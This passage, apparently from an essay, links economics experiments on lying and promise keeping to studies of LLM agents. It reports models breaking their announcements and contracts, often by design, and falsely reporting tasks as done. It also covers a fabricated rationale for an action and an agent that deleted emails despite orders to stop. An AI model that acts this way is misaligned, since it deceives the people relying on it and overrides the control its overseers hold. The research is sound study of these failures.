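Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) showed in *Deception* that guilt aversion can account for the order of the three lying rates. Suppose the informed player thinks the listener expects $10. In the first row, the lie leaves the listener with $5 instead of $6, which adds $1 of disappointment. In the other two rows, it leaves the listener with $5 instead of $15, but adds only $5 of disappointment, because a listener who expects $10 isn't disappointed to get $15. A guilt-averse player lies if the gain exceeds the added disappointment times *g*, the player's sensitivity to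 guilt. The player therefore lies if *g* is below 1 in the first row, below 0.2 in the second and below 2 in the third. This predicts the most lying in the third row and the least in the second, as was observed. The same order holds if the player is unsure what the listener expects.

Battigalli and colleagues don't claim that guilt alone explains why people avoid lying. They point to other experiments in which many people avoid lies that would leave everyone better off. Poker players, by contrast, lie freely between deals about the cards they held. Nobody at the table expects the truth, so nobody is let down.

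Experiments with private die rolls remove the listener almost entirely. A participant rolls a die unseen, reports the number and receives more money for a higher report. The experimenters can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the reports with what a fair die would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If each spot on the die pays a dollar, honest reports average $3.50 and a selfish participant always collects $6. The pooled result corresponds to an average of about $4.10.

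Lying about a die roll hurts only the experimenter's budget, so fear of disappointing somebody is unlikely to be why people refrain from it. This restraint persisted even when the stakes were much larger. Abeler and colleagues used new experiments to compare many possible explanations, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel found signs of both motives in a 2018 experiment. Participants drew a number from one to ten and earned more for reporting a higher one. Most liars claimed the maximum, but some claimed less, and these partial lies were more common when the experimenters couldn't check the true number. An 8 looks less suspicious than a 10 when nobody can check, but experimenters who can check will detect either lie, so the liar may as well claim the full amount. Partial lying also increased when the researchers made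 the top outcome rarer, which made claims to have drawn it harder to believe.

### A lie is not the same as a broken promise

A false report about a die is false when the speaker makes it, but "I will roll" is a lie only if B already intends not to roll. If B means it and later takes the 14, B has broken a promise without lying.

The difference matters for A. Suppose B minds only insincerity, and writing something insincere costs B 10. A false promise would bring B 14 − 10 = 4, less than the 5 B gets if A stays out, so B never sends one. But if B writes the note sincerely and reconsiders after A goes in, the cost of 10 doesn't arise, and B prefers the 14 from breaking the promise to the 10 from keeping it. A dislike of insincerity limits what B will say, but only a cost of breaking the promise, *k*, affects what B does afterwards. If B foresees having no such cost, B can't sincerely promise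 in the first place. The die-rolling studies are therefore strong evidence about honesty but only indirect evidence about promise keeping.

The behavior of Vanberg's Bs who changed partner also suggests that the two are separate. Those who had written "I will roll" to their first partner rolled for the next one no more often than Bs who had written no such message. If they had disliked making their own words untrue, the earlier message should have made them roll more often. They seem to have felt an obligation to the person who received the promise. However, they knew that a switch was possible and may have thought the promise would lapse if it happened.

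The wording of a promise can still make people more reluctant to lie about a fact. *The aversion to lying* (Lundquist, 2009) reports an experiment in which sellers knew their own skill and could write to a buyer about it. Sellers were more reluctant to lie when the lie was bigger or the message was a stronger promise. They lied least often when they wrote in their own words, which fits the weak effect of Charness and Dufwenberg's pre-printed promise.

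### Being seen to break a promise

Part of people's apparent preference for keeping their word may be a wish not to be seen breaking it. Psychologists and economists call a person's concern with how others see them "social image" and concern with how they see themselves "self-image". Social image differs from the value of a reputation in future dealings because it can matter even between strangers who will never meet again.

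The evidence on observers is mixed. Deck and colleagues' double-blind experiments found no effect of hiding choices from the experimenter. More recent work varies what the other players can see. In *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2025), participants took an honesty oath before a game in which they knew more than the other players. Self-image and the other players' opinion mattered to the people who took the oath, while a passive observer seemed to matter less. A later version of the work, *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026), reports that oaths greatly increased truth-telling, and that people who broke them became vague instead of telling blatant lies. Knowing that someone had signed an oath was neither necessary nor sufficient for the other players to trust them, and they relied on experience.

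In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak (2025) gave promisors an excuse. Paired students at the University of East Anglia could exchange ready-made promises to do their best to bring about an even split of £6 each, rather than £10 for themselves and nothing for their partner. To choose between the splits, a participant had to complete 15 short counting puzzles. If time ran out first, the computer picked one at random.

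Participants learned how the time limit worked only after they had promised. In one condition they had five minutes, more than twice as long as the slowest person in a trial run had needed, so a partner who got nothing could be almost sure that the other person had chosen that outcome. In the other condition the computer could stop the task at any moment, so a partner who got nothing because of a broken promise might think the computer was responsible.

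Among participants who had exchanged promises and then got to choose, 24% took the £10 when they had no excuse and 51% when they had one. In pairs who couldn't communicate, about 80% took it with or without an excuse. So participants seem to have minded being seen to break a promise much more than being seen to be selfish, though Grubiak suggests that people who had worked for the right to choose may have felt entitled to the money.

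Nearly half of the promisors still shared equally when they could have blamed the computer. They may have been protecting their self-image, and Grubiak looked for signs of this in how long they took to finish the puzzles. Someone who wanted the £10 without feeling like a cheat could dawdle until the computer stepped in, which would give an even chance of the selfish split. Nobody seems to have done so. Participants who could exchange promises finished the puzzles in 103 seconds on average, against 102 for those who couldn't communicate and 111 for a control group with no partner. This counts against one form of self-deception, but people may still have kept their promises to go on thinking well of themselves, and dawdling over easy puzzles might also have hurt their self-image.

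In the trust game, B has an excuse for breaking a promise to roll the die, because an A who gets nothing may have been unlucky. Suppose B would pay *s* dollars to avoid A being certain that B broke the promise, and proportionally less to avoid a mere suspicion. If A was 90% confident that B would roll, an A who gets nothing will be 40% sure that B didn't. Not rolling always leaves A with that suspicion, but rolling does so only one time in six, so rolling saves B 5/6 × 0.4 × *s*, or a third of *s*. If *s* is 6, B saves only $2 by rolling, which is less than B gains by breaking the promise, so B would break it. Without the die, A would know what B had done, so the same B would save $6 by keeping the promise and would keep it.

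Here a sceptical A makes B more likely to roll, which is the opposite of what guilt aversion predicts. If A was only 50% confident that B would roll, getting nothing leaves A about 86% sure that B cheated. Rolling then saves the same B about 4.3, enough to make B roll. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows why experimenters can't treat every response to A's beliefs as evidence of guilt.

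### How the motives combine

A person can have several of these motives at once. If B minds both breaking a promise and disappointing A, B keeps the promise when

*k* + 10*gt* ≥ 4

If B has a *k* of 2.5 and a *g* of 0.25 and thinks A is 80% confident, breaking the promise costs B 2.5 for the broken word and 2 in guilt. Together these exceed 4, so B rolls. If B thinks A is only 50% confident, the total falls to 3.75 and B doesn't roll. A's expectations matter to this B only because *k* already supplies 2.5 of the 4 needed. A B with a *k* of 5 rolls whatever A expects, because *k* alone exceeds 4.

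There is stronger evidence that people keep promises out of obligation to the promisee than out of guilt over disappointing the promisee's expectations. Vanberg found evidence of this obligation when expectations were nearly equal, and promisors in Ederer and Stremitzer's study gave generously even when they thought little was expected of them. Expectations have a smaller effect that varies with the setting, although they explained the results better than obligation did in the one-sided game closest to the running example. Concern for social image adds to both motives, and how much it adds depends on how easily a promisor can blame something else.

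A large *k* is the most convenient of these motives for A, because B only has to remember the promise, recognise it as B's own, and know who received it. B doesn't need to guess what A expects or worry about what A will find out.

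## Whether AI agents do what they announce

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in B's position, where a player has made a public announcement and must then act. It used six one-shot games for three to five players, with the model as the only real player. The experimenters chose every player's announcement, including the model's own, then gave the model the announcements and the rules and asked for its action. On average, the action differed from the model's announcement in 56.6% of scenarios.

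This figure counts every mismatch, including some that benefit everyone. In one game, three agents share a lake, and each can catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. In one scenario, the model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one instead, the lake survives and the others get four each, but Shi and colleagues still count the model's choice as a lie.

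They therefore sorted departures by who gained from them, assuming that the other players did as they had announced. The last column of the table shows how often the models made each kind of departure when the scenario allowed it.

| Departure | The agent | The group | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Is no worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Gains | 27.7% |
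| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | Doesn't gain | 19.3% |

In the example, catching one fish is a win-win departure, while catching none is altruistic because it saves the lake but leaves the model with nothing.

If B promises to roll and then doesn't, B gains 4 at A's expense, which is a selfish departure from the promise. The closest match among the six games has diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. At a table of five, a diner who announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one gains 3.8, and the other four lose 1.2 each. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B did this whenever they had the chance.

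The average for selfish departures is much lower, partly because other models made them less often. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) reports a rate of 20% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 10% for Qwen3-30B. The average also includes scenarios in which a harmless departure was possible and had a higher payoff.

An agent that ignores its own announcement provides a baseline for judging how much the announcements mattered. For each combination of the other players' announcements, the experimenters tried every announcement the model could have made. An agent that ignored its own would therefore still match it by chance in half of the scenarios in the three games with two options, and in a sixth of them in the three games with six. Its departure rates would be 50% and 83%, or 67% on average. GPT-5-mini had these same rates in every game. The nine-model average of 56.6% is only ten points below the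 baseline, and about a third of that gap is due to Qwen3-30B, which departed from its announcement in just 29.4% of scenarios.

Announcements written by the experimenters had little effect on what most of these models did. Charness and Dufwenberg's results with printed sheets suggest that ready-made promises also influence people less than promises in their own words, even though the Bs who sent the sheets had chosen to do so. The prompts also told the models that their goal was to maximize their payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own as well, but the human results are a reason to test this.

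### What the models wrote about their choices

The models also gave a brief reason for each action. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reasons for 20,428 departures from announcements on how far they acknowledged the departure. Half never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without noting that the action differed. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "adjusting". Only 5% used explicit language such as "lie" or "break promise", and 12% included strategic reasoning, for instance about whether the others would depart too.

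Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly optimizing their payoffs without reflection, rather than deceiving deliberately. But many of the reasons that didn't mention the announcement came from two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. They left it out of more than 80% of their reasons, compared with 38% for the other seven models together.

A model's failure to mention something in its reasoning is weak evidence, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. The reasons the models did give could also be made up. In one scenario, the experimenters chose Claude Sonnet 4.5's announcement for it, which was that it would catch no fish. The model then caught five and explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". That can't be the reason for the announcement, since the model didn't choose it.

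### Letting the models choose what to announce

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds.

1. Each agent wrote a private plan, stating what it intended to do and what it would say.
2. The agents made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
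3. Each agent saw all the announcements and then privately chose its action.
4. The agents learned what everyone had done and rated how far they trusted one another.

The private plan helps to distinguish promises the agent never meant to keep from those it meant to keep but later broke. Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the agent's announcement already differed from its plan.

Besides the fishing and bill-splitting games, agents played one in which they could contribute to a shared pool and another in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half of the group go. In the volunteering game, everyone loses heavily unless at least one agent gives up a small gain. In the effort game, the lowest effort by any agent determines everyone's reward. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the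 share of those breaches that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill-splitting | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

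Every model was fairly reliable in at least one game and unreliable in at least one other. Agents broke 49% of their announcements on average across all games and models, so choosing what to announce didn't make them dependable. About four fifths of the breaches were premeditated. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where it had planned to do what it announced before nearly all of its breaches.

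A private plan is also text that the model generates, and it may not reflect what actually produces the action. The prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, a hint that the two might differ. The experimenters also showed each agent its plan again just before it acted, so the plan and action may agree partly because the model was continuing text it had just been shown. Even so, when an agent announces something other than its plan and then carries out the plan, new information from the other players probably did not cause the breach.

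### Helpful breaches and unhelpful honesty

GPT and Llama agents broke almost all of their announcements in the bill-splitting game. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2.00 a round. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and each earned 2.99 a round, almost the 3.00 that full cooperation brings.

Telling the table that you will order the expensive dish offers the others nothing, so it is closer to a warning than to a promise in the ordinary sense. The others are better off if you then order the cheap dish, but counting mismatches between announcements and orders gives this the same weight as breaking a promise to order the cheap dish.

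A falling breach rate can be misleading too. In the first round of the same game, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. They broke only 6% of their announcements in the second round, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The rate fell because they had mostly begun to announce the expensive dish. They kept ordering it, so their earnings stayed at 2.00.

In the shared-pool game, each agent starts a round with 5 tokens. Contributions grow by half and are split equally, so each agent earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. Over ten rounds, the breach rate fell from 97% to 5% for GPT agents and from 100% to 8% for Claude agents. By then the GPT agents usually did what they announced, but they were earning only 5.03 each, which means they were contributing almost nothing. The Claude agents had become more cooperative as well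 as more honest. They were earning 6.07 each, which means they were contributing about two tokens each.

Experience didn't always reduce breaches. Llama agents broke at least 83% of their shared-pool announcements in every round, and GPT agents' breach rate in the volunteering game rose from 10% to 33%.

### When different models play together

An agent that does well among copies of itself can do badly among other models. In the bill-splitting game, a Llama agent that announced first at a table with four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. When the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned even less, 0.23 with GPT agents and −0.10 with Claude agents. When GPT and Claude agents shared a table, they nearly always ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2.00 each.

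Shi and colleagues attribute the Llama agent's losses to conflicting conventions. In their view, Llama agents act as if announcements were binding and order the cheap dish when the others announce it, while GPT and Claude agents treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish anyway.

The losses are clear, but this explanation is doubtful. Among themselves, Llama agents broke nearly every announcement they made in this game, which they would be unlikely to do if they treated announcements as binding. They may tend to order the cheap dish whatever anyone says. The explanation also doesn't predict that when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents would come out well ahead, with 4.38 each against 1.53.

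The bar game fits the simpler idea that models have different habits, which others can exploit. Llama agents usually announced that they would go out and then stayed at home. A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 a round, out of a maximum of 10, while the Llama agents earned almost nothing. An agent that believed their announcements would have expected a crowded bar and stayed at home too.

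### Promises the models didn't have to make

In both studies by Shi and colleagues, every player made an announcement, even if it had nothing to promise. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let agents decide whether to say anything about their intentions. Groups of five agents contributed to a shared pool over 20 rounds, and in most versions they could send messages in their own words. The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25%.

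Agents broke their promises much less often in this study than in the others. Alibaba's Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises, about ten times the rate of any of the other five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents again had instructions to maximize their own earnings, so that instruction alone doesn't explain the high rates in the other studies. In groups without a manager, the share of agents who contributed anything rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public messages.

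One likely reason for the low rates is that each agent wrote its message and its contribution in a single response, with no chance to hear from the others and reconsider. B, by contrast, makes a promise and has to keep it only after A goes in.

The same agents were much less reliable when they had to keep a promise later. In some versions they elected a manager who could reward or punish them, and candidates privately offered rewards in return for votes. Of the deals the researchers could trace to the end, both parties kept only 18%. The voter broke 39% and the manager 33%. Some of these breaches may have been unavoidable, since each voter had one vote and could receive offers from several candidates.

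Honesty also depended somewhat on the rules about punishment. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke no promises. When agents could not tell who had punished them, these models broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. DeepSeek V3 broke none under either rule, while Qwen Plus broke about 21% under both. With only five runs per condition, the small increases could be due to chance.

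Free messages also let an agent be honest about an unwelcome choice. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two agents that had cooperated for a while in a repeated game and then both defected. One had announced that it would defect that round but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and they soon did. In a pair that couldn't send messages, the agents' moves stopped matching after a single defection, and both ended up defecting every round. These are only two games, but they suggest how an honest warning can keep one defection from leading to continued defection by both agents.

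Counting broken promises misses agents that deceive without promising anything. In another study, Shi placed agents in a resource-gathering simulation that didn't require announcements. When the agents planned to deceive, they did so by keeping quiet, which a check of their messages can't detect.

### Contracts, and an instruction to keep them

Newer models still break agreements when a prompt tells them only to maximize their own gains. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers under simulated eleven-week catering contracts with alternating payments and deliveries. The experimenters supplied the contracts rather than having the models negotiate them. The other party was a program that kept to the contract for as long as the model did.

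The share of games in which a model breached first ranged from 16% to 90%, depending on the model and its role. The 90% was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. Its position was then very like B's after A has gone in, because the other side had already performed and there was no further business to protect. The same model met its obligations on 83% of its turns before any breach by the supplier, so it looks less reliable when measured by whole contracts than by individual obligations.

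When acting as the supplier, Claude Opus 5 breached the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. In one game, a Claude supplier stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. The models breached about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so difficult contracts don't explain the overall pattern.

The breach rate fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the experimenters added a few words to the prompt telling the models not to breach first or giving them institutional reasons to comply, such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again. Keeping the contract cost the models money. With both additions, suppliers earned substantially less than a program that honoured its contracts and maximised its earnings within them.

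If these rates carried over to the trust game, A would get an average of 1 by going in with a B that breaks its promise 90% of the time, and 8.7 with a B that breaks it 13% of the time. A gets 5 by staying out. The same model could be either B, depending on its instructions, which A usually can't see.

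## Promises an AI agent is unable to carry out

In the experiments described so far, the models that broke their promises could have kept them. But an AI agent can also promise something it cannot do. If you ask a simple chatbot to remind you tomorrow to pay the rent, it may answer, "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am." No reminder will arrive, because the chatbot runs only when someone sends it a message.

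An agent that promises something it can't do is like player B in the trust game promising to roll a die that B doesn't have. If A goes in, A gets nothing, no matter how much B dislikes breaking promises or disappointing people.

### Empty commitments

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "empty commitment" for an agent's promise to do something after its current reply, when nothing in its tools or the way it runs could carry the promise out. Such a promise can fail for three reasons.

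- **Capability:** the agent has no tool for the job. It says "I'll email you the summary" but can't send email.
- **Timing:** the agent won't be running at the promised moment and can't schedule anything, as with the rent reminder.
- **Other people:** someone else would have to act, and the agent can't ask them to. It says "A colleague will call you back" but has no way to reach a colleague.

Whether a promise is empty, meaning that the agent has no way to carry it out, depends only on the agent's setup when it makes the promise. A developer can therefore detect an empty promise from a single reply and a list of the agent's tools, but has to wait and see what the agent does to detect a deliberate breach.

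An agent with a reminder tool can keep the rent promise, but only if it uses the tool before its turn ends. If it writes "I'll remind you at 9 am" and never sets the reminder, Tang and colleagues call the promise unanchored. The user is let down just as if the agent had no tool, but this agent should use the tool it has, whereas an agent without one should decline or get one. Agents also sometimes make no promise and instead falsely report success, as in "Done! Reminder set".

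### How often agents promise the impossible

Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests for things that outlast a conversation, such as reminders, callbacks and remembering a preference for next time. They gave these to four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the table, a reply fails if it contains an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false report of success.

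| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools: clock, calculator, document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

The models could see their tools but were not told in the prompt whether they would run again after replying. Each extra tool mostly removed the failures it was suited to prevent. With a scheduler, the models almost stopped making promises that failed because of timing, but they kept promising emails they couldn't send.

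GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it. When it had a scheduler, 1.2% of its promises that needed a tool were unanchored, compared with 7.6% for the small models. These results may be slightly biased in its favor, because the researchers also used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge all the replies.

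The 45.9% rate is probably somewhat too high. Human annotators read some of the flagged replies as honest refusals or questions, and the rate falls to 31.5% if every such disagreement is counted as the automatic judge's mistake. The rate also covers only replies to requests for later action, and such requests used to be rare. Tang and colleagues estimate that chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contain about 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 replies.

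The role a developer gives the model also affects what it promises. When the prompt cast the small models as customer-support agents without tools, they failed less often, in 30.6% of replies. But 27% of their promises said that a colleague or team would act, compared with about 1% for a general assistant.

### Three fixes and their costs

Tang and colleagues tried three ways of preventing these failures. The simplest was to add a few facts to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second was to add rules that named the available tools and forbade promising any later action without calling one. The third was to check each reply automatically and have the model rewrite those that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

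| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A refusal is needless if the agent had the tools to do what the user asked. The rules raised the rate of needless refusals from about 7% to about 16% for the small models with a scheduler. Agents without tools couldn't do any of the things requested, so none of their refusals were needless.

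Rewriting looks best, but the comparison is biased towards it because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results. Rewriting doesn't set a reminder, but it changes "I'll remind you" into an admission that no reminder is coming, so the user knows to set an alarm. In the trust game, an honest refusal like this lets A stay out and keep 5 instead of going in and getting nothing.

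### Remembering to act at the right time

A scheduler can wake an agent at 9 am, but many promises depend on an event, such as "I'll book the appointment when a slot opens." The agent must remember the intention while doing other things, notice the event and then act, which psychologists call prospective memory.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether eight models could carry out delayed tasks at the right time during a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent continued with an everyday activity and decided whether any of its delayed tasks was due. Some cues were in places the agent had to check, such as a clock or an inbox. The score fell when the agent missed a task or acted at the wrong time.

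The researchers tried eight ways of organising the agents. With the best one, which let the agent switch on a periodic reminder to check for news, the models averaged 65.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. Under every arrangement, agents carried out at most half of the tasks they had learned about on an earlier day, and at most half of those that someone had since changed. Agents caught less than 17% of the cues that appeared somewhere other than the clock or the story itself. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked for news of a library hold. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes helped agents catch more of these cues but also led to many more actions at the wrong time.

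Agents often fail to act on information they still have. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give warnings that earlier parts of a conversation call for. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi and later says they have arrived, so the model should remind them to take the cello. When asked directly about such facts, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (word fragments). But as conversations grew to that length, the share in which it gave the warning unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40%.

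Explicit requests help a great deal, which is encouraging because agents often make promises in response to them. On tasks like the cello example, asking for a warning raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 57% to 100% in short conversations. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, the rate was still 81%, but it fell to 41% if the user's last message also asked for something else. GPT-5.2, a newer model, gave 98% of the warnings in short conversations without being asked, but it also gave a warning in 56% of the cases where the reason for one no longer applied.

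One remedy is to keep a separate list of unfinished intentions and compare it with each new event. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system and tests it on PM-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 43% of its tasks on time without a memory system and 70% with this one. If B fully intended to roll but had to remember to do it later at these rates, going in would be worth 4.3 to A without the system and 7.0 with it. A should therefore go in only with the system, although B is equally sincere in both cases.

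### When the agent loses the promise

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, the software around the model usually replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a promise, the agent continues the task as if it had never made that promise.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction of the agent's context, and according to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. It continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records, and Yue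 had to run to the computer to stop it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with an open-weight model that was told not to delete emails without permission. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary left out the instruction. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. A separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary kept more than 90%.

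Stronger models also lose instructions when they summarize their context. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents a long task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules and the tenth about two, even though the prompt asked the models to preserve constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

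In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue the task. If promises behave like instructions, "I'll add a search box" should survive summarization much more often than "I won't touch your database". *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reports that users of coding agents have also complained that agents acted on plans still awaiting approval.

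People also forget promises, and they keep diaries for much the same reason that an agent needs a separate list of its promises. But a person who has forgotten a promise often remembers it when the promisee complains, which an agent cannot do if its only record of the promise was in the deleted text.

### Copies that don't know about the promise

Many copies of an agent can run at once, and when one makes a promise, the others have no record of it unless they share one. One copy may promise to hold a shop's last bicycle for a customer while another sells it, so the promise is broken even though neither copy decided to break it.

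Coding agents already have this problem when they divide a task among sub-agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) counts 804 instances of recurring problems in such work, a third of which arose because sub-agents used the same files or settings without coordinating. In one case, a sub-agent created a test file, another replaced it, and the first kept working with the wrong file.

Checking first doesn't always prevent these conflicts. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes one agent that deletes a definition from a program because nothing uses it, while another sees that the definition exists and adds code that depends on it. The program breaks even though both agents checked. The copies in the bicycle shop would need a system that reserves the bicycle as part of making the promise, so that no other copy can sell it.

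Companies use shared booking systems to prevent two employees from promising the same booking to different customers. An AI agent may need one too, even when it seems to the customer like a single assistant.

### Who can release the agent from its promise?

An agent must also know whether its promise still stands. If Alice no longer wants the meeting room that an agent promised to book, she can release the agent from its promise. But a colleague in a group chat might also tell the agent not to bother. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that rank alone doesn't determine who may release the agent. Alice can, and so can anyone she names or anyone authorised by the policy of the organisation running the agent.

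The experiment tested six models in 1,440 simulated workplace chats. In each, a team member asked the agent to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. The agent's promise to do it was prewritten in the chat. Someone then cancelled the request, except in a control version, and the condition later came true. The table covers chats in which the agent had no policy on who could cancel.

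| Model | Acted although Alice had cancelled | Dropped the promise, without asking Alice, because a colleague or bot cancelled | Dropped the promise although nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The last column, where nobody had cancelled, is a baseline for the one before it. Llama dropped promises about as often in both, so it was mostly forgetting them or failing to act. GPT-6.1 Sol's 28% averages very different cases. It usually asked Alice when a colleague hinted that the room wasn't needed, but it dropped the promise 83% of the time when a colleague cancelled outright, and every time when Alice's manager did.

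Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite problem. It would acknowledge Alice's cancellation with "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then book the room a few turns later, breaking this second promise.

Stating in the prompt who could cancel helped the models that deferred to colleagues. With this policy, GPT-6.1 Sol handled 81% of cases correctly, up from 50%. The policy didn't help Qwen3.5-9B remember that Alice had cancelled. Letting the models keep a ledger of their promises helped them remember cancellations, but without the policy they often recorded a colleague's cancellation as valid. Adding the ledger to the policy raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49% to 83%, and raised that of the other four models tested with it by 4 to 10 points.

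A ledger that listed only the promise and the person it was made to could make an agent more likely to act on cancelled promises. Gemma did so 53% of the time without such a ledger and 74% of the time with one, because the ledger still showed the promise as open. An agent's ledger therefore needs to show whether a promise still stands and who changed its status.

### Principals and developers who can overrule the agent

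The organisation running an agent writes the agent's policy, so it can let its managers cancel any request, including one the agent has promised to fulfil. The person who received the promise may never see that policy. The organisation can also tell the agent to break a promise, take away the tool it needs or switch it off. The company that developed the model can retrain it or withdraw it from service.

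Most promises that an agent is unable to carry out have a human counterpart. For example, a sales assistant may promise a refund that the manager refuses to pay, or an employee may be dismissed before finishing a promised job. An overruled employee can usually still argue with the manager or warn the customer, but an agent can warn the customer only if it is still running and its principal has left it a way to do so.

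Retraining has no close human counterpart. An employer can forbid an employee to keep a promise but can't remove the employee's dislike of breaking promises. A developer may be able to remove a similar disposition from a model by retraining it after it has made a promise. Even changing the prompt might be enough, because once the other side had performed, a principal could delete an instruction like the one that reduced breaches in the catering experiments.

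In the trust game, suppose B is certain to roll unless its principal intervenes. A should go in only if the chance of intervention is below 50%, or below 30% if staying out pays 7. A can't judge that chance from B's sincerity, because intervention depends on the principal's interests, and the principal may gain if B breaks its promise.

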